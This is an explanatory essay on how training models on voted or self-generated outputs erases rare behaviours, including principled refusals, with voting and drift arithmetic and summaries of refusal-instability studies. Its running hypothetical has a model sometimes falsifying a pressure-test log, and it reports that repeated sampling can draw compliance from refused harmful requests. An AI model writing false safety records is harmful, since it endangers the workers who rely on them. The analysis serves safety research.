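# Training AI models on consensus outputs and the loss of minority behaviours

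## Rare behaviours, voting and self-training: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and then on examples of good answers. Models now supply many of those examples: answers on which several attempts by one model agree, answers on which several models agree, and ordinary text that earlier models wrote. This material is cheap to produce, and where a question has one right answer, the agreed answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. Selecting for agreement removes occasional mistakes, but it can also remove unusual valid solutions and refusals that the model makes rarely but for good reason.

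What disappears depends on the way in which a behaviour is rare, and on the route by which outputs turn into training data.

### Behaviour as a frequency

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampling program draws one and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. These steps produce a probability distribution over whole answers, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The random seed determines the sequence of random numbers used in the draws. The program also divides the model's score for each token by a setting called the temperature, T, so that a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A high temperature flattens the distribution, so the program draws less probable tokens more often. At temperature zero the program always takes the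 most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. It is measured by counting how often the model does so. "This model refuses to explain lock-picking" is shorthand for something like "it refused in 93 of 100 runs". What the model did in the other seven runs is equally part of how it behaves.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) made this count for refusals. It tested 876 harmful requests from two standard collections on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and another AI model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew more than one kind of decision, though one differing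 answer out of 20 was enough to count. On a stricter measure, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 7% to 12% of requests.

Decisions on requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Across 112 of these requests, an average of only 57% of the answers to each request matched its most common decision, compared with 99% for 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, so they are rough, but a gap this large would probably remain even if many requests were misclassified. The suggested explanation is that refusals are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

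The exact percentages are uncertain because no person checked the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the answers of all four models. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of them and agreed with Haiku 89% of the time. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed decision fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Haiku also gave mixed labels to some sets of identical answers. Some of the changes were between refusing and partly answering, and counting partial answers as refusals cuts the four-model average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Even then, a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies on about one request in nine.

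All four models are small. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, some of them newer and the largest with 27 billion parameters. They found the same kind of leakage at the extreme temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the refusals a model gave under greedy decoding remained refusals under sampling. But for 14.5% to 38% of the requests a model refused under greedy decoding, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, whose refusals may be steadier.

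In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, much of the random variation between answers comes from the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five separate reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and then five answers from each text. Answers that shared a reasoning text varied much less than answers that shared only the prompt. For one request about identity theft, a small model complied in nearly every run when its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might do it, and refused in every run when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking.

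A behaviour can matter even if it is rare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises existing consistency scores because they don't estimate how many failures to expect under sustained use. Training can also change how often a behaviour occurs. If a model refuses a request 93 times in 100 and training raises that to 100, the model becomes more consistent, but it also loses the behaviour seen in the other seven responses.

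### Three senses of "minority"

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant asks a model to fill in the inspection log so that a relief valve appears to have passed a pressure test that nobody carried out. The model declines to falsify the record, and gives its reason: the next shift will rely on the log. This is a principled refusal, meaning that the model declines for a reason it can state, as opposed to failing at the task or refusing by mistake. Such a refusal can be rare in three different ways. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

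Declining is a minority behaviour *by sample* if one model declines in fewer than half of its answers to the same prompt. For example, it might decline six times in 20 and write the false entry the other 14 times.

Declining is a minority behaviour *by model* if it is usual in a few models of a group and absent in the rest. For example, one model out of five might decline 19 times in 20 while the other four fill in the log. Some less serious habits do belong to one family of models. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models and found the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on size, and in at most 2% of the poems by any other model.

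Declining to write a false safety record is a minority behaviour *by occasion* if the model nearly always declines but is rarely asked, perhaps in one training prompt in a million.

A vote within one model can remove a refusal that appears in only a minority of its samples. If 6 of 20 samples refuse and 14 write the false entry, the false entry wins, and training on it teaches the model to write it. When only one of five models refuses, but does so in 19 of its 20 samples, a vote within that model keeps the refusal, and training on the result would make the model even more likely to refuse. Only a vote across models can remove this refusal, because the model has one vote in five, however reliably it declines.

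A behaviour that is a minority by occasion, such as refusing a rare request, is at risk mainly because the request may never appear in the training data. Voting is less of a danger, since most of the model's answers to the request are refusals and a vote among them keeps the refusal. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) note in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that an event with a probability below one in M appears, on average, less than once in a sample of M. If the request is missing from the sample, a later model trained only on that sample has no example of the refusal to learn from.

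These senses can overlap. For example, one model in five might decline a request that is itself very rare. In every case, a vote counts answers regardless of the reasons behind them, so it treats a principled refusal, a misread question and a correct solution that few attempts reach the same way if they are equally frequent.

### How outputs become training data

Voting began as a way to answer questions, with no training involved. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 outputs instead of one, and kept the final answer that occurred most often. If the sampled answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

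argmax over a of Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

which is the answer with the highest count. The usual name is majority vote, although the winner may have less than half of the votes. The idea behind it is that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to end in the same place, while mistakes scatter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B, a large model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It left the model itself alone. An answer that lost the vote was just as likely to turn up the next time.

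The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues thought it could extend to free text if there were a good measure of whether two answers agree. Such a measure matters a great deal for refusals. Suppose that of 20 answers to the request for a false log entry, nine contain the same entry and 11 decline, each in its own words. Exact matching gives the false entry nine votes and each refusal one, so the false entry wins unless someone has decided beforehand to count all the refusals as the same answer.

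Within the year, researchers were using voted answers as training data. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. In the older technique of that name, a classifier labelled unlabelled examples and was then trained on those pseudo-labels as if they were known to be correct. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to reasoning in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had PaLM 540B generate 32 reasoned answers to each question, kept every answer that reached the most frequent result, and fine-tuned the model on those. In one of their examples, the model has to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill. Two answers calculate the tip on the whole bill and reach $108. Another calculates it on the main courses only and reaches $96, so it is excluded from the training data.

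After training, a single reasoned attempt on GSM8K succeeded 73.5% of the time, almost as often as a 40-sample vote had before. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the most frequent answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but argued that when it is wrong, fewer attempts usually support it, so it contributes less to the training set. That holds for arithmetic, but not where a model confidently does the wrong thing. The researchers also found that the best sampling temperature rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it, and took this as a sign that the model's output distribution had narrowed. This is an early hint of the method's drawback, although they did not measure the narrowing directly.

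The next step was to use the vote as a reward. In reinforcement learning a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) sets out the loop:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of one to every answer that matches it and zero to the rest, update the model, and start again.

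*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used such a reward to train a model on a benchmark's unlabelled questions, then tested it on the same benchmark. Both methods are forms of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent outputs across samples, wordings or formats.

Repeated voting differs from the single round of 2022 because each update to the model changes the answers available for the next vote. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how the pool of candidates can narrow until alternative correct solutions become hard to sample. The reward also discards every answer outside the winning group, regardless of quality, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

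*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons such votes go wrong. A vote over a small sample may by chance miss the answer that the model gives most often, which more sampling corrects. Or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong, in which case more sampling only reinforces the error. This second problem is in general impossible to identify without outside supervision, and the model that falsifies the log 14 times in 20 is an example of it.

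In self-distillation, a developer gives a model extra context, records its responses, and trains the same model to respond that way without the context. The method involves no vote. It goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which used it to train the effect of a long prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless into the model. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe the current form, in which the same model fills two roles. As the "self-teacher" it receives the context along with the question, and as the "student" it receives the question alone. The context can be a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses an article and a worked answer as context to teach the model new facts.

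The effect therefore depends on what the context favours. If it tells the model to follow the site manager's wishes about the log, the self-teacher will refuse less often, and the student will learn to do the same even when its prompt doesn't mention the manager. A refusal can disappear this way even if it was the model's usual answer. A context that quotes the plant's safety code would have the opposite effect. Context can also have unintended effects. Kara and Ersoy found that showing the self-teacher a reference solution pushed the student to change even steps that were already correct, because another derivation differs in phrasing and approach.

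The last route is from one model to a successor, which is a model that learns wholly or partly from the outputs of earlier models. Developers sometimes train successors deliberately. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made two small reasoning models by training existing open models on about 800,000 outputs of its much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences that had tipped one of these small models towards refusing or complying and fed them to the other, and the outcomes were broadly similar. They suggest inheritance from DeepSeek-R1 as one possible explanation, but they tested only a handful of prompts, too few for a firmer conclusion. Succession also happens unintentionally, when model-written text reaches the web and developers later collect it as training data.

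### Selection and drift, model collapse and mode collapse

These routes change the frequency of a behaviour through selection and drift, two terms from population genetics. Selection is change that happens because the procedure favours or disfavours the behaviour. Voting selects for whatever is frequent, and self-distillation selects for whatever its context encourages. Drift is change from sampling chance alone. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses both in very simple text models that predict each word from the few before it. Under drift, the expected frequency of a rare form stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual frequency varies randomly. If new text wholly replaces old, a form that one generation happens to leave out is lost permanently. Selection need not harm rare forms, and in Riis's model a rule that publishes text for its quality,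 correctness or novelty can preserve structure that indiscriminate copying would erase.

A larger sample protects a rare refusal against drift, but it doesn't help when the refusal loses a vote because it really is the less frequent answer. In that case, a larger sample may make the loss more certain.

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degeneration over generations of models, in which models pollute the training data of those that follow. The later models first lose information about rare cases, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. They argue that the catastrophic versions are readily avoidable, because many of the alarming results rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard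 all earlier data at each step. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously, and this is the sense of the term relevant to minority behaviours.

Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's outputs on one or a few typical answers, and it can happen without training successive generations of models. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated samples are then similar, and rare but better outputs become harder to find. In the poems that Matthews and Hamilton collected, every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its output. The most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a much smaller set of published human poems. Yet each model also had a long tail of words and rhymes that it seldom used. A user can still reach that tail by sampling enough, but a successor trained on a modest number of the same poems may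 get no examples of it.

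## Theory of voting: what happens to a minority in one round

Elementary probability predicts how fast voting removes a minority behaviour. Take the request for a false entry in the inspection log, and suppose the model answers it in only two ways: it declines with probability p, or writes the entry with probability 1 − p. A developer samples n answers, with n odd so that there can be no tie, and keeps the more frequent behaviour. The chance that declining wins is

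f(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are refusals.

Suppose the developer holds such a vote on many similar requests and trains a successor that reproduces the winning answers exactly as often as they won. The successor then declines with frequency f(p). With n = 15, declining needs at least eight votes to win.

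| Frequency before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 40% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 35% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 99.6% | over 99.999% |

A behaviour that starts at 20% almost disappears in one round, and one that starts at 40% almost disappears in two. The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half, so a behaviour that starts at 60% rises to 99.4%. This is the purpose of voting when the behaviour is giving the right answer to a sum, but the arithmetic is the same when the behaviour is falsifying a safety record.

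A minority behaviour wins less often as the sample grows. One that appears in 40% of answers wins the vote about 32% of the time with five answers, 5% with 63 and 2% with 101. For two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove that the less common one wins with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), where n is the number of answers sampled and p is the probability that any one of them is the less common answer. Its chance of winning therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows. The bound is loose for small samples. With p = 20% and n = 15, it is 6.7%, while the actual probability is 0.4%.

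The second-round figures assume that the successor generalises, so that after one round it declines any request of this kind 21% of the time. If it instead memorised a separate answer for each request, it would always decline 21% of the requests and never decline the rest, and a second vote on the same requests would change nothing. Real training probably does some of both.

Without a vote, self-training changes the frequency of refusals only through random drift. If the developer trained the successor on all 15 answers to each request, an average of 15p of them would be refusals, so the expected frequency would stay at p.

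### Which answers count as the same

Most requests allow more than two answers, so the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. *CITE* (2026), a statistical procedure for checking such votes, therefore tests whether an answer is the most probable one, a weaker condition than having more than half the probability.

A minority refusal can win a vote when the compliant answers are split. Suppose a model refuses in 26% of its answers, always in the same words, and complies in the other 74%, spread evenly over ten different answers. Each compliant answer has a frequency of 7.4%, so the refusal is the most common answer. It finishes strictly ahead in about 57% of votes with 15 samples and in more than 90% of votes with 64. If the vote instead counts only two labels, "refused" and "complied", the refusal needs eight votes out of 15 and gets them only about 2% of the time. The model behaves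 identically in both cases, so the choice of labels determines whether training will make it refuse more or less.

Something like this may happen in practice. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a majority-vote reward on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. Their program used the end of each answer as that answer's label. Refusals tend to end in stock phrases such as "cannot comply", while compliant answers end in many different ways. Khattar and colleagues suggest that this is why their training strengthened refusing more than complying.

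A labelling program can also leave refusals out of the vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* sampled 32 responses to each mathematics problem, counted votes only among those from which a program could extract a solution, and dropped the problem if there were none. This rule is sensible for mathematics, but if a developer applied it to requests that a model might decline, a single compliant answer would beat 31 refusals.

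For free text, *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Its method groups responses with similar embeddings into clusters, picks the largest, and returns the response closest on average to the others in it. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar method that sets the number of clusters automatically.

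The number of votes for refusing depends on how the answers are grouped. One answer to the engineer might say only that the model can't help, another might explain that the next shift will rely on the log, and a third might decline to enter a pass but offer to record that the test is overdue. A coarse grouping counts all three as votes for refusing, but a finer one might split them, or put the third with the false entries because both contain text for the log. Even if the refusals win as a group, the method returns their most typical member, so an unusual reason for declining can still disappear.

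*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that if merging equivalent answers lifts the acceptable answer above its largest competitor, a vote that would have amplified an error will correct it instead. But merging can lift an unacceptable answer just as well. For example, grouping all the compliant responses to the engineer combines their votes into a larger total for compliance.

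### The vote as a reward

So far the vote has acted as a filter on the training data. When it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the old model. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of an answer y with reward r(y) is

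new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, apply this to voting, with a reward of one for the winning answer and zero for every other. If the old model gave the winning answer with probability w, then Z = 1 + w(exp(1/β) − 1).

Suppose the model writes the false entry 60% of the time and declines 40% of the time, the false entry wins the vote, and β is 0.5. Then exp(1/β) is about 7.39 and Z is about 4.83. The false entry rises to 0.6 × 7.39/4.83, or 92%. The probability of every losing answer is divided by Z, so declining falls to 0.4/4.83, or 8%. With β at 0.1, declining would fall to about one answer in 33,000.

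Developers often use far smaller values. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also uses it. At that setting, if two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded one ends up more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

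GX-Chen and colleagues claim that under common settings the training target itself concentrates on one kind of answer, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would produce a model that does the same. Part of the reason is that small reward differences have an exponential effect. The other part is that the formula multiplies the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and the training never favours the rarer one. If one correct solution is 15 times as common as another with the same reward before training, it is still 15 times as common afterwards, whatever the value of β.

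*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) draws a milder conclusion from the same formula. When every reward is zero or one, the target for very small β is the old model restricted to the outputs that earn the reward. In one example, five outputs have probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three earn the reward. The target gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%, so it does not collapse onto a single output.

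On this account, a real model collapses further than the target because it can only approximate the target. Dymetman compares two candidate approximations. One keeps the three good outputs in their original proportions but produces a bad output 7% of the time. The other produces a bad output only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single good output. When β is small enough, the objective favours the second candidate because it gets the reward more often.

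This disagreement matters when several different correct solutions all earn the reward. It makes little difference to an answer that loses a vote, because that answer earns no reward and Dymetman's target excludes it completely as β approaches zero.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, as long as β is above zero, the penalty keeps some probability on every answer the old model could give, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is formally correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter. With β at 0.001, the refusal that began at 40% would end with a probability that has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation better: maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty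 only opposes it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

Actual training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. Some developers also measure the penalty from a moving starting point. In Wang and colleagues' method, each step uses the previous step's model as its "old" model. With β at 0.5, two full rounds would take the refusal from 40% to 8% and then to about 1%. *Semantic Voting* (2025) mentions a method called ScPO, which trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the most-voted answer and avoid the least-voted, so the rarest answer becomes an explicit negative example.

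If the developer takes a new vote after every small update, an early lead tends to grow. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more frequent, so it wins the next vote more easily. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which answer the model eventually settles on. In their basic theory, each answer has its own adjustable score and the updates are very small. An answer that starts clearly behind then never wins, while chance decides between leaders that start almost level. In one simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the one that started second won 30% of the runs.

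A refusal well behind the leading answer is therefore less likely to win under many small updates than in a single vote of 15, where it might win by luck. Real networks complicate this, because changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Hwang and colleagues show that these side effects can let the runner-up win, and sometimes even an answer further behind.

### Votes across a group of models

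The same arithmetic applies when a developer pools the answers of several models. Suppose one model in ten always declines to falsify the log and the other nine always write the same false entry. If each model contributes 15 answers, the pool contains 15 refusals and 135 false entries. The refusal would win 15 to 0 in a vote among the refusing model's own answers, but it always loses the pooled vote. Taking more answers from each model doesn't help, because the refusal's share stays at 10%.

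Refusals therefore remain at 10% of the training data if a developer holds a separate vote within each of the ten models and then trains a successor on all ten winners, but they disappear if the developer pools the models' answers before voting.

Pooling also hides which models the refusals came from. Ten models that each decline 10% of the time would produce, on average, the same pool as one model that always declines and nine that never do. In the first group, refusing might be little more than noise, and a vote among any one model's own answers would nearly always remove it, whereas in the second it is one model's settled disposition.

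The refusal would reach a majority of the pool only if the other nine models declined more than 44% of the time on average. Otherwise, it can win only if the compliant answers split. If the nine models wrote a different false entry on every run and the developer counted only exact matches, the single refusing model would win with 15 identical votes.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

The main theoretical argument for voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

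- Each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability is greater than one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

If both hold, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches 100%. This chance is again the binomial sum f(p), where p is the chance that a single voter is right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of 15 reaches the right decision 79% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

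With more than two options, the correct answer can win a vote without a majority. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that, with independent samples, it only has to be the most probable answer. If there are k options and the most probable one leads the next by a margin δ, the chance that it loses a vote of n samples is at most (k − 1)exp(−nδ²/2). A model that is right only 26% of the time can therefore still benefit from voting, provided no single wrong answer is as probable as the correct one.

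Samples from one model satisfy the independence condition only in a narrow sense. Once the model and the prompt are fixed, each sample uses fresh random numbers, so the samples are independent. But the model also has to be right more often than wrong on that prompt, and on some prompts it isn't. Averaged over all prompts, the model may well be right more than half the time, but the errors are then no longer independent. All the samples come from the same trained network, so if one misreads a question, the others are likely to misread it too.

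People who vote on the same evidence face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lying witnesses who seem honest and mislead most of a jury at once. It describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the assumptions that make one condition plausible tend to make the other implausible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independent voters "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. In the encyclopedia's version, the accuracy of a very large group levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the shared evidence points to the correct answer.

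Measurements by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan fit this. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 500 competition problems. A single attempt was right 47.1% of the time, and a vote among ten attempts was right 61.6% of the time. A vote among 50 reached only 62.2%, and a vote among 100 did no better. By then the vote reliably produced the model's most common answer, which was wrong on more than a third of the problems.

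Different models may make less similar errors than copies of one model, but they also differ in ability. According to the encyclopedia, unequal ability is the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. If one model has learned to recognise a falsified safety record and nine have not, adding the nine to the vote makes the result worse.

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct regardless of how the group votes, which raises a difficulty for refusals. The assumption is plausible for the log entry, because nobody carried out the test and a rule against false safety records would settle the matter. For some of the copyright requests on which Larsen found refusals least stable, people may disagree about the standard itself. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, but the theorem doesn't need objective moral facts.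 A standard that people agreed on beforehand is enough, so a developer's written policy could serve.

Correctness has to be defined independently of the vote. If "correct" means whatever most samples or models answer, the majority is right by definition and the theorem provides no evidence for trusting it. The encyclopedia also describes a problem with badly defined questions. In an election, some voters may judge which candidate would best serve the public good, while others judge which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Similarly, one response to the engineer may depend on whether the entry could hurt someone, and another on whether the user has the authority to request it. Counting such responses together doesn't estimate the answer to either question.

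Even where there is a clear standard, voting helps only if the model meets it more than half the time. If declining is right and the model declines only 40% of the time, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse. A majority vote over 15 samples gives the right result 21% of the time, and the chance approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

Majority voting also takes no account of how much harm each mistake does. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that the most common answer is the best choice if all errors are equally bad. Suppose that a false safety record does ten times as much harm as a needless refusal, and that the model's 40% is a fair estimate of the chance that declining is right. Writing the entry then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for declining. At this ten-to-one ratio, declining is the better choice whenever the chance that it is right exceeds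 one in eleven, but it is likely to lose a two-way vote unless the model declines more than half of the time.

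## Theory of repeated copying: how rare behaviours disappear by chance

A rare refusal can disappear through drift even if a developer skips the vote and trains the successor on every answer in the sample.

### Drawing from a bag

The standard model of this kind of loss comes from population genetics, where Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced it independently in the 1930s. Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, describe it as drawing coloured balls from a bag. The bag holds N balls, each standing for one copy of a gene, and the two colours stand for two variants of that gene. The next generation forms as follows:

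1. Draw a ball at random.
2. Put a new ball of the same colour into a second bag.
3. Return the original ball to the first bag.
4. Repeat until the second bag also holds N balls, then discard the first bag and start again from the second.

If a share p of the balls is red, the chance that the next generation contains exactly k red balls is C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Neither colour has an advantage, so any change in the share of red balls is due to chance.

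Riis shows that refitting a very simple text model is exactly the same process, with words in place of gene variants and the text in place of the bag. The model records only how often each word occurs. It produces a new text by drawing N words at random with those frequencies. The new text replaces the old one, and the next model's frequencies are the word counts in the new text divided by N.

Refusals fit the same scheme if the successor declines exactly as often as its training answers do, which the earlier arithmetic on voting also assumed. Suppose the model declines to falsify the inspection log with probability p, and the developer trains the successor on N of its answers to such requests. Then:

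- The expected frequency of refusals in the successor is still p.
- The variance of that frequency is p(1 − p)/N.
- The chance that a batch of M answers contains no refusal at all is (1 − p)ᴹ.

With p = 1% and N = 100, the standard deviation is one percentage point, as large as the frequency itself. The sample contains no refusals about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. With 500 answers, the chance of no refusals falls to about 0.7%.

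| Frequency of the behaviour | Absent from 100 answers | Absent from 500 | Absent from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | practically never | practically never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

The chance that the sample contains no refusals is (1 − p)ᴹ, which is close to exp(−pM) when p is small. It therefore depends almost entirely on pM, the expected number of refusals in the sample. The chance is 37% when pM is 1 and 0.7% when pM is 5.

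N here is the number of answers to this kind of request, which may be tiny even in an enormous training set. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the contexts in which a model predicts the next word. If there are many contexts, each gets few samples, and variety within each one disappears quickly. A refusal that is a minority by occasion is at risk solely because the request is rare. If one prompt in a million asks for a false safety record, a sample of a million prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such request, even if the model would decline every one.

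### What happens over many generations

The chance that a rare behaviour has disappeared grows with each generation. With 100 answers per generation, a refusal that starts at 1% of answers has a 53% chance of having disappeared by the second generation, nearly 75% by the fifth and more than 80% by the tenth.

If the process continues indefinitely, every run ends with the model either always declining or never declining, because the frequency of refusal fluctuates randomly until one behaviour is gone. The expected frequency is still p at the end, and the final frequency can only be zero or one, so a share p of runs must end at one. The refusal therefore disappears with probability 1 − p, which is 99% for a refusal that starts at 1%. Seddik and colleagues prove similarly that, in a choice among many words, the probability that a given word is the sole survivor equals its original frequency.

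Repeated copying gives a refusal that starts at 40% a 40% chance of eventually becoming universal, whereas votes among 15 answers cut its frequency to 0.6% in two rounds. Copying would also sometimes make a rare error universal, which a large vote would almost never do.

Diversity declines more slowly than rare behaviours disappear. One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. Seddik and colleagues show that its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. This is because two answers drawn from the successor trace back to the same training answer with probability 1/N, and are then identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the previous model, and are as likely to differ as any two of that model's answers.

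With N = 100, this measure of overall diversity falls by only 1% in the first generation and takes 69 generations to halve. But a behaviour that starts at 1% frequency has a 37% chance of disappearing in that first generation, so a developer who monitored only overall diversity would probably miss the loss.

Complete uniformity takes far longer than the loss of rare cases. For a given starting distribution, the average number of generations until only one word is left grows at least in proportion to N and at most in proportion to N², and simulations by Seddik and colleagues suggest that the growth is closer to N. With a thousand samples per context, that could mean hundreds of generations or more, so the early loss of rare cases is the more practical concern.

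Riis ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations in which new text replaced all the old text, 41% to 47% of the original distinct words remained, depending on the author. Only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences remained, because all three words have to survive and recur in the same order.

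In a smaller trial, Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text. Over the generations, the variants declined and the standard spellings became more common. Rare legitimate words also declined, because drift removes rare forms whether they are errors or valuable.

### Why zero is final in the model, and less so in a neural network

If a sample contains no refusals, the successor's refusal frequency is zero, and no later sample will contain any. Mathematicians call this state absorbing because the process cannot leave it. Riis's result depends on the text model giving zero probability to anything it has not seen.

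Even simple text models often have some protection against losing phrases permanently. When Riis's three-word model is given an unfamiliar pair of words, it falls back on the last word alone, so it can sometimes regenerate a phrase that had disappeared. But many other phrases share that last word, so the prose becomes more generic. Refusals could change in a similar way, with a successor still declining to falsify the log but giving a stock apology instead of the reason about the next shift.

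Blythe and McKane describe a version of the bag model with mutation, in which zero is no longer absorbing. Each copied ball has a small chance of changing colour. In terms of refusals, let u be the chance that a copied refusal turns into compliance, and v the chance that a copied compliant answer turns into a refusal. The probability that the next answer is a refusal is then

(1 − u)p + v(1 − p).

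When p = 0, this equals v, so refusals can return. If v is 0.1% and each generation has 100 answers, refusals that have disappeared have about a 10% chance of reappearing in the next generation.

A neural network has two properties that resemble mutation. The exponential formula that turns its scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero and, more importantly, the network generalises. A successor that has never encountered a request to falsify a pressure test may still refuse one if it has learned to decline requests to falsify medical records. Either property could make a network lose the refusal more slowly than the bag model predicts, or recover it later.

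This protection is limited, because a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to be sampled, and many sampling programs discard the least probable tokens altogether. Generalisation can also work against the refusal. In the mutation model, the expected frequency moves towards v/(u + v) instead of staying at p. If u is 10% and v is 0.1%, a refusal that starts at 40% moves towards a long-run average of about 1%. This could happen in a successor that has learned, from thousands of other requests, to fill in forms as instructed.

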